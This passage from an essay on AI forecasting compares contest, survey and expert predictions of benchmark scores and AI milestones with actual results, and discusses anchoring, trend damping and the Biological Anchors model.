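The two tournament groups had forecast 2024 and 2030, so in August 2023 Steinhardt could judge them only by comparing their forecasts with the latest Metaculus forecast for 2024. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the experts' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% and 30%. Results should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile about 5% of the time. Grading one forecast against another is unreliable, and two benchmarks would be too few for a reliable ranking even with the real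 results.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate. It ran for four months, until October 31, 2022, and rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members of the combined groups argued and forecast again. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, so lack of effort is a less likely explanation here than on Hypermind.

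By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes. One question concerned QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. Another asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

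| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The chance of any exact score is close to zero, so the benchmark figures are best read as the chance of a score at least that high. For a well-calibrated group, these figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. All eight are below 50%, and the superforecasters' are all at or below about 20%. A calibrated forecaster would get four figures that low less than once in 500 times if the four questions were independent, but they were far from independent, since a good year for language models raises all four scores.

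Although the experts did better on these questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical accuracy overall, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that there is little evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects.

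The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. People who always stayed too close to current values would have expected too little change in these technologies too. If the participants anchored, they did so on AI and not on carbon capture, and that difference needs explaining. They may have heard more promises about clean energy than about mathematics benchmarks.

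### The 2025 survey

AI Digest's survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and 421 people answered at least some of its questions about the end of 2025. Most of them found the survey through social media or a newsletter. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that several well-known AI forecasters shared their answers publicly, so some of their followers may have taken part. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, an unusual view even among people who work on AI.

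The survey's benchmarks all had some connection to automating AI research. RE-Bench sets open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 means matching an engineer's reference solution. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, OSWorld tests everyday computer use, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics. Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the results. The last column shows the expected gain as a share of the actual gain, so a figure below 100% means the median forecast was too low.

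| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain / actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

By the same measure, the gain forecast for MATH in 2021 was only 13% of the actual gain in the first year. The median forecasts in 2025 were much closer, with some too high and others too low. But some of these results are less precise than they look. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, and untested newer models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores at the beginning and end of the year come from somewhat different tests.

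When forecasting Cybench scores, some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were without looking at how fast scores had been rising. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because a model that is good at hacking competitions invites scrutiny. This was sensible to consider, since the forecasts were of the best published score, but the companies were less secretive than these respondents expected.

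Forecasters who expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified argued that companies were training their models to do well on it and that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI finds these arguments reasonable and is somewhat puzzled that the score stopped at 81%, since 87% of the problems had been solvable by at least one model.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts than those who expected them later, but the difference between the two groups' average accuracy scores was small and not statistically significant. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting very fast progress, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. They report in the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that they did well on Cybench and that their worst answers were too high, one person's on SWE-bench Verified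 and the other two's on RE-Bench.

Survey respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat from its own models from medium to high, which Epoch AI counts as having happened. OpenAI's rule allowed a high rating if a model helped an expert develop a novel threat or gave meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that models could not develop truly novel threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they wrongly doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. Respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern.

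### Early signs for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again, and it closed on January 25, 2026. One question asks how quickly the time horizon on software tasks, as measured by the organization METR, doubled during 2026, according to *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a Manifold prediction market on the same question. Early in the year, the market's traders gave about a 70% chance to a doubling time below four and a half months. Forecasters who are asked for a doubling time instead of a final value don't need to calculate compound growth, and this change in the question reduced exponential growth bias in laboratory experiments. The answers depend on METR's measurements as of the end of December.

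Other forecasts for 2026 looked too low within months. In April and May, a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted the longest time horizon an AI model would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. The record when the panel began was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the panel closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

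An increase from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 or 3.5 hours at the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is close to the 2019 to 2025 trend for time horizons at 50% success. These experts may not have calculated it that way, but their median matches a log-linear extrapolation of the older trend, so the low forecasts do not show that they were thinking linearly.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, did use the trend in time horizons explicitly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra describes a forecast from January 2026, when the record was about five hours at 50% success. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because the trend might have sped up. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra wrote that by early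 March the forecast already seemed "clearly too conservative". Cotra knew that time horizons grow exponentially, so if that judgment holds at the end of the year, the mistake was in the rate of growth.

### Simple rules against human forecasters

If biased judgment makes people forecast AI badly, a rule that uses no judgment might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's participants with two such rules. The no-change rule predicts that a quantity will keep its current value, and the trend rule predicts that its recent trend will continue. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it only weakly outperformed the no-change rule and did not outperform the trend rule.

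The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no nuclear attack will look very accurate in most years. The no-change rule is a poor guide to AI. It would have predicted no gold medal at the olympiad and no improvement on MATH, MMLU or QuALITY. The superforecasters were too pessimistic on all four questions, but they expected some progress.

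The trend rule's accuracy on an AI benchmark depends heavily on when someone applies it. On June 29, 2022, the best score on MATH had barely moved since the previous summer, so the rule would have predicted about 7% for the following June. A day later, with Minerva's 50.3% included, a straight line through the two yearly scores gives 94%. A logistic curve through the same points gives 93%, and repeating the growth factor gives an impossible 367%. The actual result was 69.6%. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were much more accurate than any of these, probably because they considered what Minerva had changed and which improvements remained.

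The 2025 survey allows another rough comparison. On OSWorld, the best score went from 12.2% in April 2024 to 24.5% at the end of that year, according to figures that Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, showed to respondents. Continuing this for another twelve months gives:

| Method | Forecast for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| No change | 24.5% |
| Straight line | 43% |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% | 54% |
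| Respondents' median | 60% |
| Constant growth factor | 69% |
| Result | 72.6% |

The respondents did better here than a straight line or an S-curve. The constant growth factor came closest, but it would have predicted a score of nearly 200% a year later. This comparison illustrates the rules but doesn't properly test them, because there were only two earlier scores and the tasks changed during the year.

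Metaculus, which has a larger sample, analyzed all the AI questions on its website and found that its crowd forecasts clearly outperformed naive baselines. It was responding to a critic who had called its forecasts on yes-or-no questions close to chance. Metaculus said this held only for a small subset of its questions, or if a Brier score of 0.207 counts as a coin flip. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. A score of 0.207 is modestly better than that, and the crowd did better on questions that asked for a number.

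### Whether the misses show anchoring

If forecasters anchor, their forecasts should move with the starting value they have in mind. FrontierMath comes closest to testing this, because OpenAI announced o3 while the 2025 survey was open, raising the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI finds that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement (near 11%) and about 10 points too high afterward (near 51%). The median of all respondents was almost exactly right, partly because the two errors offset each other.

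The random numbers from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune would have produced a similar pattern, but o3's score was real information and people were right to respond to it. The errors still suggest a bias, because people who forecast before o3 had seen a score of 2% and guessed too low, while those who forecast afterward treated one large jump as a sign of more to come and guessed too high. Epoch AI's author describes making the second mistake, having thought that even 75% was a reasonable forecast. Anchoring explains the low forecasts better than the high ones, because someone anchored on 24% should not forecast 51%.

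Some of the starting values given to respondents were wrong. AI Digest told them that the best score on Cybench was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 62%, 27 points above the figure respondents saw. The same increase from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, or 71% if calculated in log-odds. The true result was 82%, so the outdated baseline could explain about half of the miss. A low forecast therefore does not prove that a respondent who trusted the survey's figure adjusted too little from it.

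On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, some respondents started from a baseline that was too high. They used the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3, which Binksmith and colleagues did not count because o3 had five attempts at each problem. The best eligible score was 62% in December and had reached only 70% by May 2025. Starting nearly ten points above the eligible score would help explain why the median forecast was too high. A few respondents reasoned from 55%, because the organizers did not update the survey's reference figures until several weeks after it opened, but they were too few to pull the median below the result.

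Hypermind's design may also have encouraged anchoring. In a comment on Steinhardt's results, someone who had taken part in both Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament recalled that Hypermind plotted current scores next to each question, and guessed that this lowered the forecasts of poorly informed participants. This is plausible, but nobody compared forecasts made with and without the plot. Giving forecasters the current score is also useful, as the Cybench question shows, and the same commenter called it a generally nice feature.

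Ignorance of recent results explains some misses at least as well. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva achieved in the summer of 2022. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to foresee Minerva, and adds that the experts may have done better only because they heard about it in time. By the final stage, some participants were citing Steinhardt's published results as a warning not to underestimate progress, and the superforecasters' forecasts had risen. On Hypermind, the median MMLU forecast in the summer of 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, could have reached 74.2%. Forecasters who had read both papers would have gone below that figure only if they had a reason to think nobody would combine those strengths.

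Some information was not public. The participant who remembered Hypermind's plots had declined to forecast MMLU because they had known GPT-4's score for months before OpenAI released it. Outsiders could have reasoned perfectly from everything published and still forecast too low a score. This problem probably gets worse as companies wait longer to release stronger models, and logarithmic graphs and training in probability won't fix it.

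Narrow distributions are another possible cause, since people give ranges that are too small even on subjects where nobody expects a trend. Lifland and Steinhardt both saw signs of this in the early contests. One reader of Steinhardt's results thought forecasters should have put the chance of an 80% score on MATH above 5%, because so few people had tried the benchmark. The reader cited LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. Forecasters who looked at how scores on other new benchmarks had changed would have had a reason to give a wide range, even without a theory of how models learn mathematics.

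In the 2025 survey, overconfidence was much less of a problem. Respondents could add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The share of intervals that contained the result ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified and averaged 81% across the five benchmarks. Only 127 to 149 people gave valid intervals for each question, and they were probably more practiced than the rest. The median forecast for Cybench was still far too low, even though most of the intervals contained the result.

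The choice of questions may matter more than any of these biases. Contest writers tend to pick prominent benchmarks with low scores, and companies work hardest on those. Minerva's result on MATH and the later record both came from models trained specifically on mathematics. Adversarial CIFAR-10 had less commercial value, and progress on it was slower than forecasters expected. If the choice of questions is the main cause of forecasting errors, forecasters can be wrong about the benchmarks in a contest even when they are right about AI in general.

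The 2025 results fit this explanation less well. SWE-bench Verified was the benchmark that companies cared about most, and Anthropic often put it first in its announcements. Respondents knew this, allowed for it and forecast scores that were too high. Cybench received less attention, but its score rose much faster than they expected. The 2023 MMLU result also fits poorly, because GPT-4 set the record without special preparation for the exam.

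These explanations are hard to separate because few of the misses are independent. Minerva alone produced the MATH result that forecasters in Steinhardt's contest, Lifland and Samotsvety, and the superforecasters in their first-stage forecasts all underestimated. GPT-4 set the MMLU record that Hypermind's forecasters missed. The same few improvements in language models drove the results on all four AI questions in the tournament, so those questions were not separate tests. The evidence for a downward bias in 2021 and 2022 is therefore much weaker than the number of bad forecasts suggests, though it is hard to dismiss when so many skilled people erred in the same direction.

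Who takes part also affects the result. The 2025 respondents expected transformative AI soon, a view few of the 2022 superforecasters held. A small group on Metaculus answered the same 2025 questions. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* lists their forecasts as 70.3% for Cybench and 70.8% for OSWorld, both closer to the results than AI Digest's medians, and 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified, which was slightly further off. These differences could easily be chance, since each question had only 8 to 12 forecasters, and the Metaculus group may also have answered later in the year.

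An organizer could test for anchoring by randomly showing some respondents today's record and others the record from six months earlier, each with its correct date. Everyone would have true information, and those shown the older record could allow for the extra six months of progress. If they still forecast lower scores than the people shown the newer record, they would be adjusting too little. AI Digest came close to running this experiment by accident when it updated its reference figures partway through the survey, but o3 appeared in the same weeks, so any change in the forecasts could reflect the new figures, the news about o3, or both.

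## Surveys of experts on distant milestones

Contest questions close within a few years, which is too soon to learn when machines will be able to do everything people can. Researchers who want a date for that milestone mostly survey experts. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known series of these surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

Survey respondents had less reason to be careful than contest participants. In 2023 AI Impacts paid them $50 each, whatever they answered. The survey took about 16 minutes, while the 2022 tournament took dozens of hours. Respondents have also had little feedback, since most of the dates they predicted are still far off.

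### The AI Impacts surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at the two main machine learning conferences. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) repeated the survey with almost identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, which extended the survey to six conferences.

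The central question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. Other respondents answer a similar question about occupations.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
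|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months. The larger sample probably didn't cause the jump, because respondents from the original two conferences answered much like the rest.

GPT-3 and the first scaling laws for language models appeared before the 2022 survey, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared after it. Researchers who reasoned from compute already had good grounds in 2022 to forecast an earlier date, but those who reasoned from what current systems could do lacked such grounds until ChatGPT. The timing of the change in forecasts therefore fits anchoring on current systems, although GPT-4 was also a good reason to expect earlier dates.

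Forecasts for narrower tasks changed little. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date became one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it became later. If researchers had based their long-range forecast on forecasts for such tasks, it's hard to see how it could have moved 13 years.

The respondents did take compute into account, though. In 2022 AI Impacts asked how much less AI would have progressed over a period if hardware costs had fallen fivefold instead of 20-fold. The median answer was 60% less. If capability rose with the logarithm of compute and depended on nothing else, the loss would be 1 − ln 5 / ln 20, or 46%. The respondents gave hardware at least as much weight as it has in a simple scaling argument, and still put machines that can do every task 37 years away.

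### Milestones that AI has since reached

The surveys also ask about specific milestones, some of which AI has now reached or nearly reached.

| Milestone | Forecast date for a 50% chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting algorithm | 2024 (2016 survey) | reached by March 2023 at the latest |
| Write a high school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 (2016 survey) | reached by early 2023 |
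| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2026 (2016 survey) | reached by early 2023 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 (2016 survey), 2045 (2023 survey) | major proof in October 2026 |
| Solve a famous, long-unsolved mathematics problem | 2050 (2023 survey) | solved in November 2026, with human guidance |

The first three forecasts gave dates that were about one to three years too late. Planned Obsolescence points out that in the summer of 2022 researchers still expected language models to take years to produce the essays and the open-ended answers, but the models did both within months.

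The mathematics forecasts were much further off, but AI has not strictly met either milestone. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Human experts have worked through the proof. The milestone requires AI to prove theorems routinely and choose them itself, and one such result doesn't show either. A month later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the full hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The survey question allows no human help after the problem is set. Even so, 2050 is hard to defend as a good forecast.

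These five are a biased selection, because a forecast that was too early can't appear in a list of milestones that AI has reached. Levermore (2023) scored the whole set of narrow tasks from the 2016 survey. The experts had expected AI to reach 9 of them by March 2023, and by Levermore's count it had reached 10. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away (0.26) or 1.5 times closer (0.29), so in the first seven years their dates had no strong overall bias.

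The errors in the 2016 forecasts mostly canceled out. Planned Obsolescence finds that language and programming advanced faster than respondents expected, while robotics and game-playing advanced more slowly. The respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but researchers in late 2023 still placed this in the future. The respondents seem to have misjudged which tasks were hard, as Erdil's argument from evolution would predict. If they had instead anchored on current abilities, all their dates should have been too late.

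### All tasks and all occupations

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 77 years later in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023.

In 2016, respondents' forecasts for the job of AI researcher contradicted the forecasts for all tasks. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, but expected it to be 109 years before machines could do an AI researcher's job. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years.

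Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the gap. Some respondents may have taken "occupations" to include more physical work, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. These differences could account for some of the 69-year gap, but probably not all of it.

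The order of the questions probably matters too. Respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before giving a date for all occupations. In 2023 they also named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that respondents gave much later dates when they were asked about specific jobs first.

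Someone who calculates a date from compute, or by continuing a trend, should get nearly the same answer to both questions. Most respondents probably made no such calculation and answered from whatever the question brought to mind. A person who has just estimated that automating surgeons' work is 40 years away may anchor on that estimate, starting from 40 and adjusting upward.

But the job questions could also correct an error. Doing every task requires a very large number of separate successes, and people tend to overestimate the chance that all of them will happen. Naming the hardest occupation makes a respondent think about the part that will take longest. The gap between the dates shows that at least one of them is badly wrong, but it doesn't show which.

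### Hanson's procedure

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, doubts researchers' direct answers about when distant AI milestones will arrive. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that people are overconfident about abstract, distant events and give different dates when the question is worded differently.

Hanson had proposed asking about the past instead. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, describes asking people with twenty years in a subfield of AI how far it had come in that time, as a fraction of the distance to human-level ability. Hanson's own guess in 2012, for work related to probability, was 5% to 10%. A few colleagues roughly agreed. If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years, the time remaining is

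20/f − 20 years.

This gives 180 years for 10% and 380 years, or the year 2392, for 5%. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* also calculates a median date of 2392 from the answers of about 15 experts whom Hanson asked between 2012 and 2017.

The division is a linear extrapolation because it assumes that every later 20-year period will cover as much ground as the first. If each period instead covered twice as much as the one before, four periods would cover 5 + 10 + 20 + 40 = 75% of the distance, and the last 25% would take about six years. The milestone would then arrive 66 years after 2012 instead of 380, even though doubling every 20 years is very slow by the standards of computing.

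Hanson considered this and asked people whether progress had sped up. Of the nine who answered, four said yes, three said the rate was steady and two said it had slowed, so a constant rate was a fair summary. The "distance" also has no unit. If an expert has in mind a scale on which progress is steady, like the capability index of Ho and colleagues, dividing is the correct rule. The fraction is then the weak point, because the expert has to know where human level lies on that scale.

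In 2013 the language researcher Claire Cardie told Hanson that natural language processing had come 20% of the way in twenty years. At that rate the field would need 80 more years. By 2023, language models were writing essays and answering open-ended questions.

AI Impacts asked researchers a similar question in its 2016 survey and applied the same division to 107 answers. The median time to human level was 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's experts. Answers from researchers with less than 10 years in their subfield implied 24 years, while answers from the eight with at least 20 years implied 142. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, in which case an average over a long career understates the current rate. Newcomers might also overrate the progress they have seen. Two-thirds of the respondents said progress was accelerating, which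 supports the first explanation and is a good reason not to use the division at all.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, began a new series in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Members of the public answer the same questions. Many of the same people answer repeatedly, so the institute can see when individuals change their minds.

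In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' even-odds date moves to the late 2050s. That is about ten years later than the date for all tasks in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, although the panel's definition leaves out physical work and is less demanding in most other ways.

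The median expert also expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach 8 hours by 2030. That is only about 1.2 doublings from the 3.4 hours they expected at the end of 2026. At the seven-month doubling time implied by their 2026 forecast, the horizon would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. Their 2030 forecast implies that the doubling time suddenly lengthens to between two and a half and three years.

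This looks like trend damping, and it is clearer here than in most of the contests because the same group gave both numbers in the same survey. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a milder slowdown, and the public's date of 2037 implies a much sharper one. A compute shortage could justify some slowing, but the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modeled doesn't begin until about 2028.

In an earlier round, from November and December 2025, experts greatly underestimated progress on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark relevant to automating AI research. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The best score for 2026 will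 therefore be at least as high as the median expert expected for the end of 2030.

A reader of the institute's report points out that the test set had only 15 problems. The best models had solved one each when the survey opened, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two new ones. That makes the jump less impressive, but it doesn't justify the experts' forecast. They expected the score to rise from 7% to 14% in the first year. Extending that increase linearly would give 42% in 2030, but they forecast only 33%. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by then.

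In 2025 the panel also considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. The proof by Alpöge and Claude fits that wording much better than it fits AI Impacts' question. The experts rightly thought the event likely, but a 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is only about 6% a year, and the proof came about a year after the forecast.

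### The effect of the wording

The form of a question can change a forecast by more than a decade. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years in which machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing every task. It gave the other half fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years, and asked for the probabilities. The first group's answers put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they average the two. The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it can't have caused that shift, since both surveys used the same mixture of forms.

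The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it asked college graduates about the risk of human extinction. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. The examples could have worked as anchors, like the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. But the answer format also differed between the groups, and very small probabilities are awkward to write as percentages, so anchoring may explain only part of the difference.

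Critics have accused the institute of building an anchor into its panel. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, with no option below "slow". Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee. Calling this slow might make respondents treat a large advance as the minimum, which would push their forecasts up.

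One of the panel's organizers replied that the question asks which scenario matches best, so "slow" also covers anything slower. Some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. A description of current abilities would also have lengthened an already long survey. The organizer added that the panel answers many other questions and that the institute is testing the effects of wording within it. The slow scenario already looks too slow in one respect, because it describes scientific breakthroughs as still coming almost entirely from human-run labs.

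The Forecasting Research Institute accepted a second criticism. Its question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and the average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a respondent who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who is guessing, so the figure isn't a probability. After the blogger titotal and others explained the error, the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

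## Published long-range forecasts checked against events

A survey median doesn't include the reasoning behind it. When a forecaster publishes inputs and a method along with a predicted date, others can later check each part separately, and they sometimes find that a sound method gave the wrong date because one input was wrong. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report.

### Biological Anchors

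Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation that wanted to know when transformative AI would arrive. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Estimate how fast better algorithms reduce that amount.
3. Forecast how much compute developers will be able to afford, given its price and their willingness to spend.
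4. For each year, work out the probability that an affordable training run is large enough.

Nobody knew how to calculate the first step directly, so Cotra used several biological quantities as reference points. (These "anchors" are unrelated to anchoring bias.) The highest was about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, an estimate of all the computation in animals' brains over the course of evolution. Others started from the capacity of one human brain and differed in how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an early review, reports the resulting probability of transformative AI as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

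It's too early to check the date, but six years of data are enough to check some of the inputs. Scott Alexander did this in the 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander relied on John Crox, who had used Epoch AI's figures to grade Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model. Davidson had added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson made similar assumptions about yearly growth. The 2.8 in the table follows from the other two expected figures.

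| | Expected growth per year | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, but they ignored that training runs were getting longer. Their mistake about algorithms accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

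Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image recognition but not on a model that didn't exist yet. Later research contradicted this assumption, finding that progress looks up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple improvements.

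Cotra treated growth as exponential throughout, started from a measured rate, and then adjusted away from it in the wrong direction, so neither anchoring nor linear extrapolation describes this mistake well.

A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Alexander describes the distance to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, covering that distance takes

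12 / log₁₀ g years.

With g = 3.6 this takes about 22 years, so a developer starting in 2020 would get there around 2042. With g = 10.7 it takes about 12 years, until around 2032. If Cotra had kept Hernandez and Brown's rate, g would have been about 4.7 and the date 2038. Cotra's model is much more detailed, but it is sensitive to growth rates in the same way. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

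The choice of anchor matters far less. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor based on the human brain, with a planning horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. Most critics in 2020 had attacked the anchors. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly objected to the report's assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, but also noticed that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image recognition. Cotra had acknowledged that, of the model's four main parts, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Cotra also warned in the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that many of the inputs were not pinned down well.

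Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, later pointed out that the model should have used ranges, not single values, for inputs such as algorithmic progress. With a wide range for algorithmic progress, the report would have put more probability on early dates. Testing which inputs most affected the forecast would have identified algorithmic progress as one of them.

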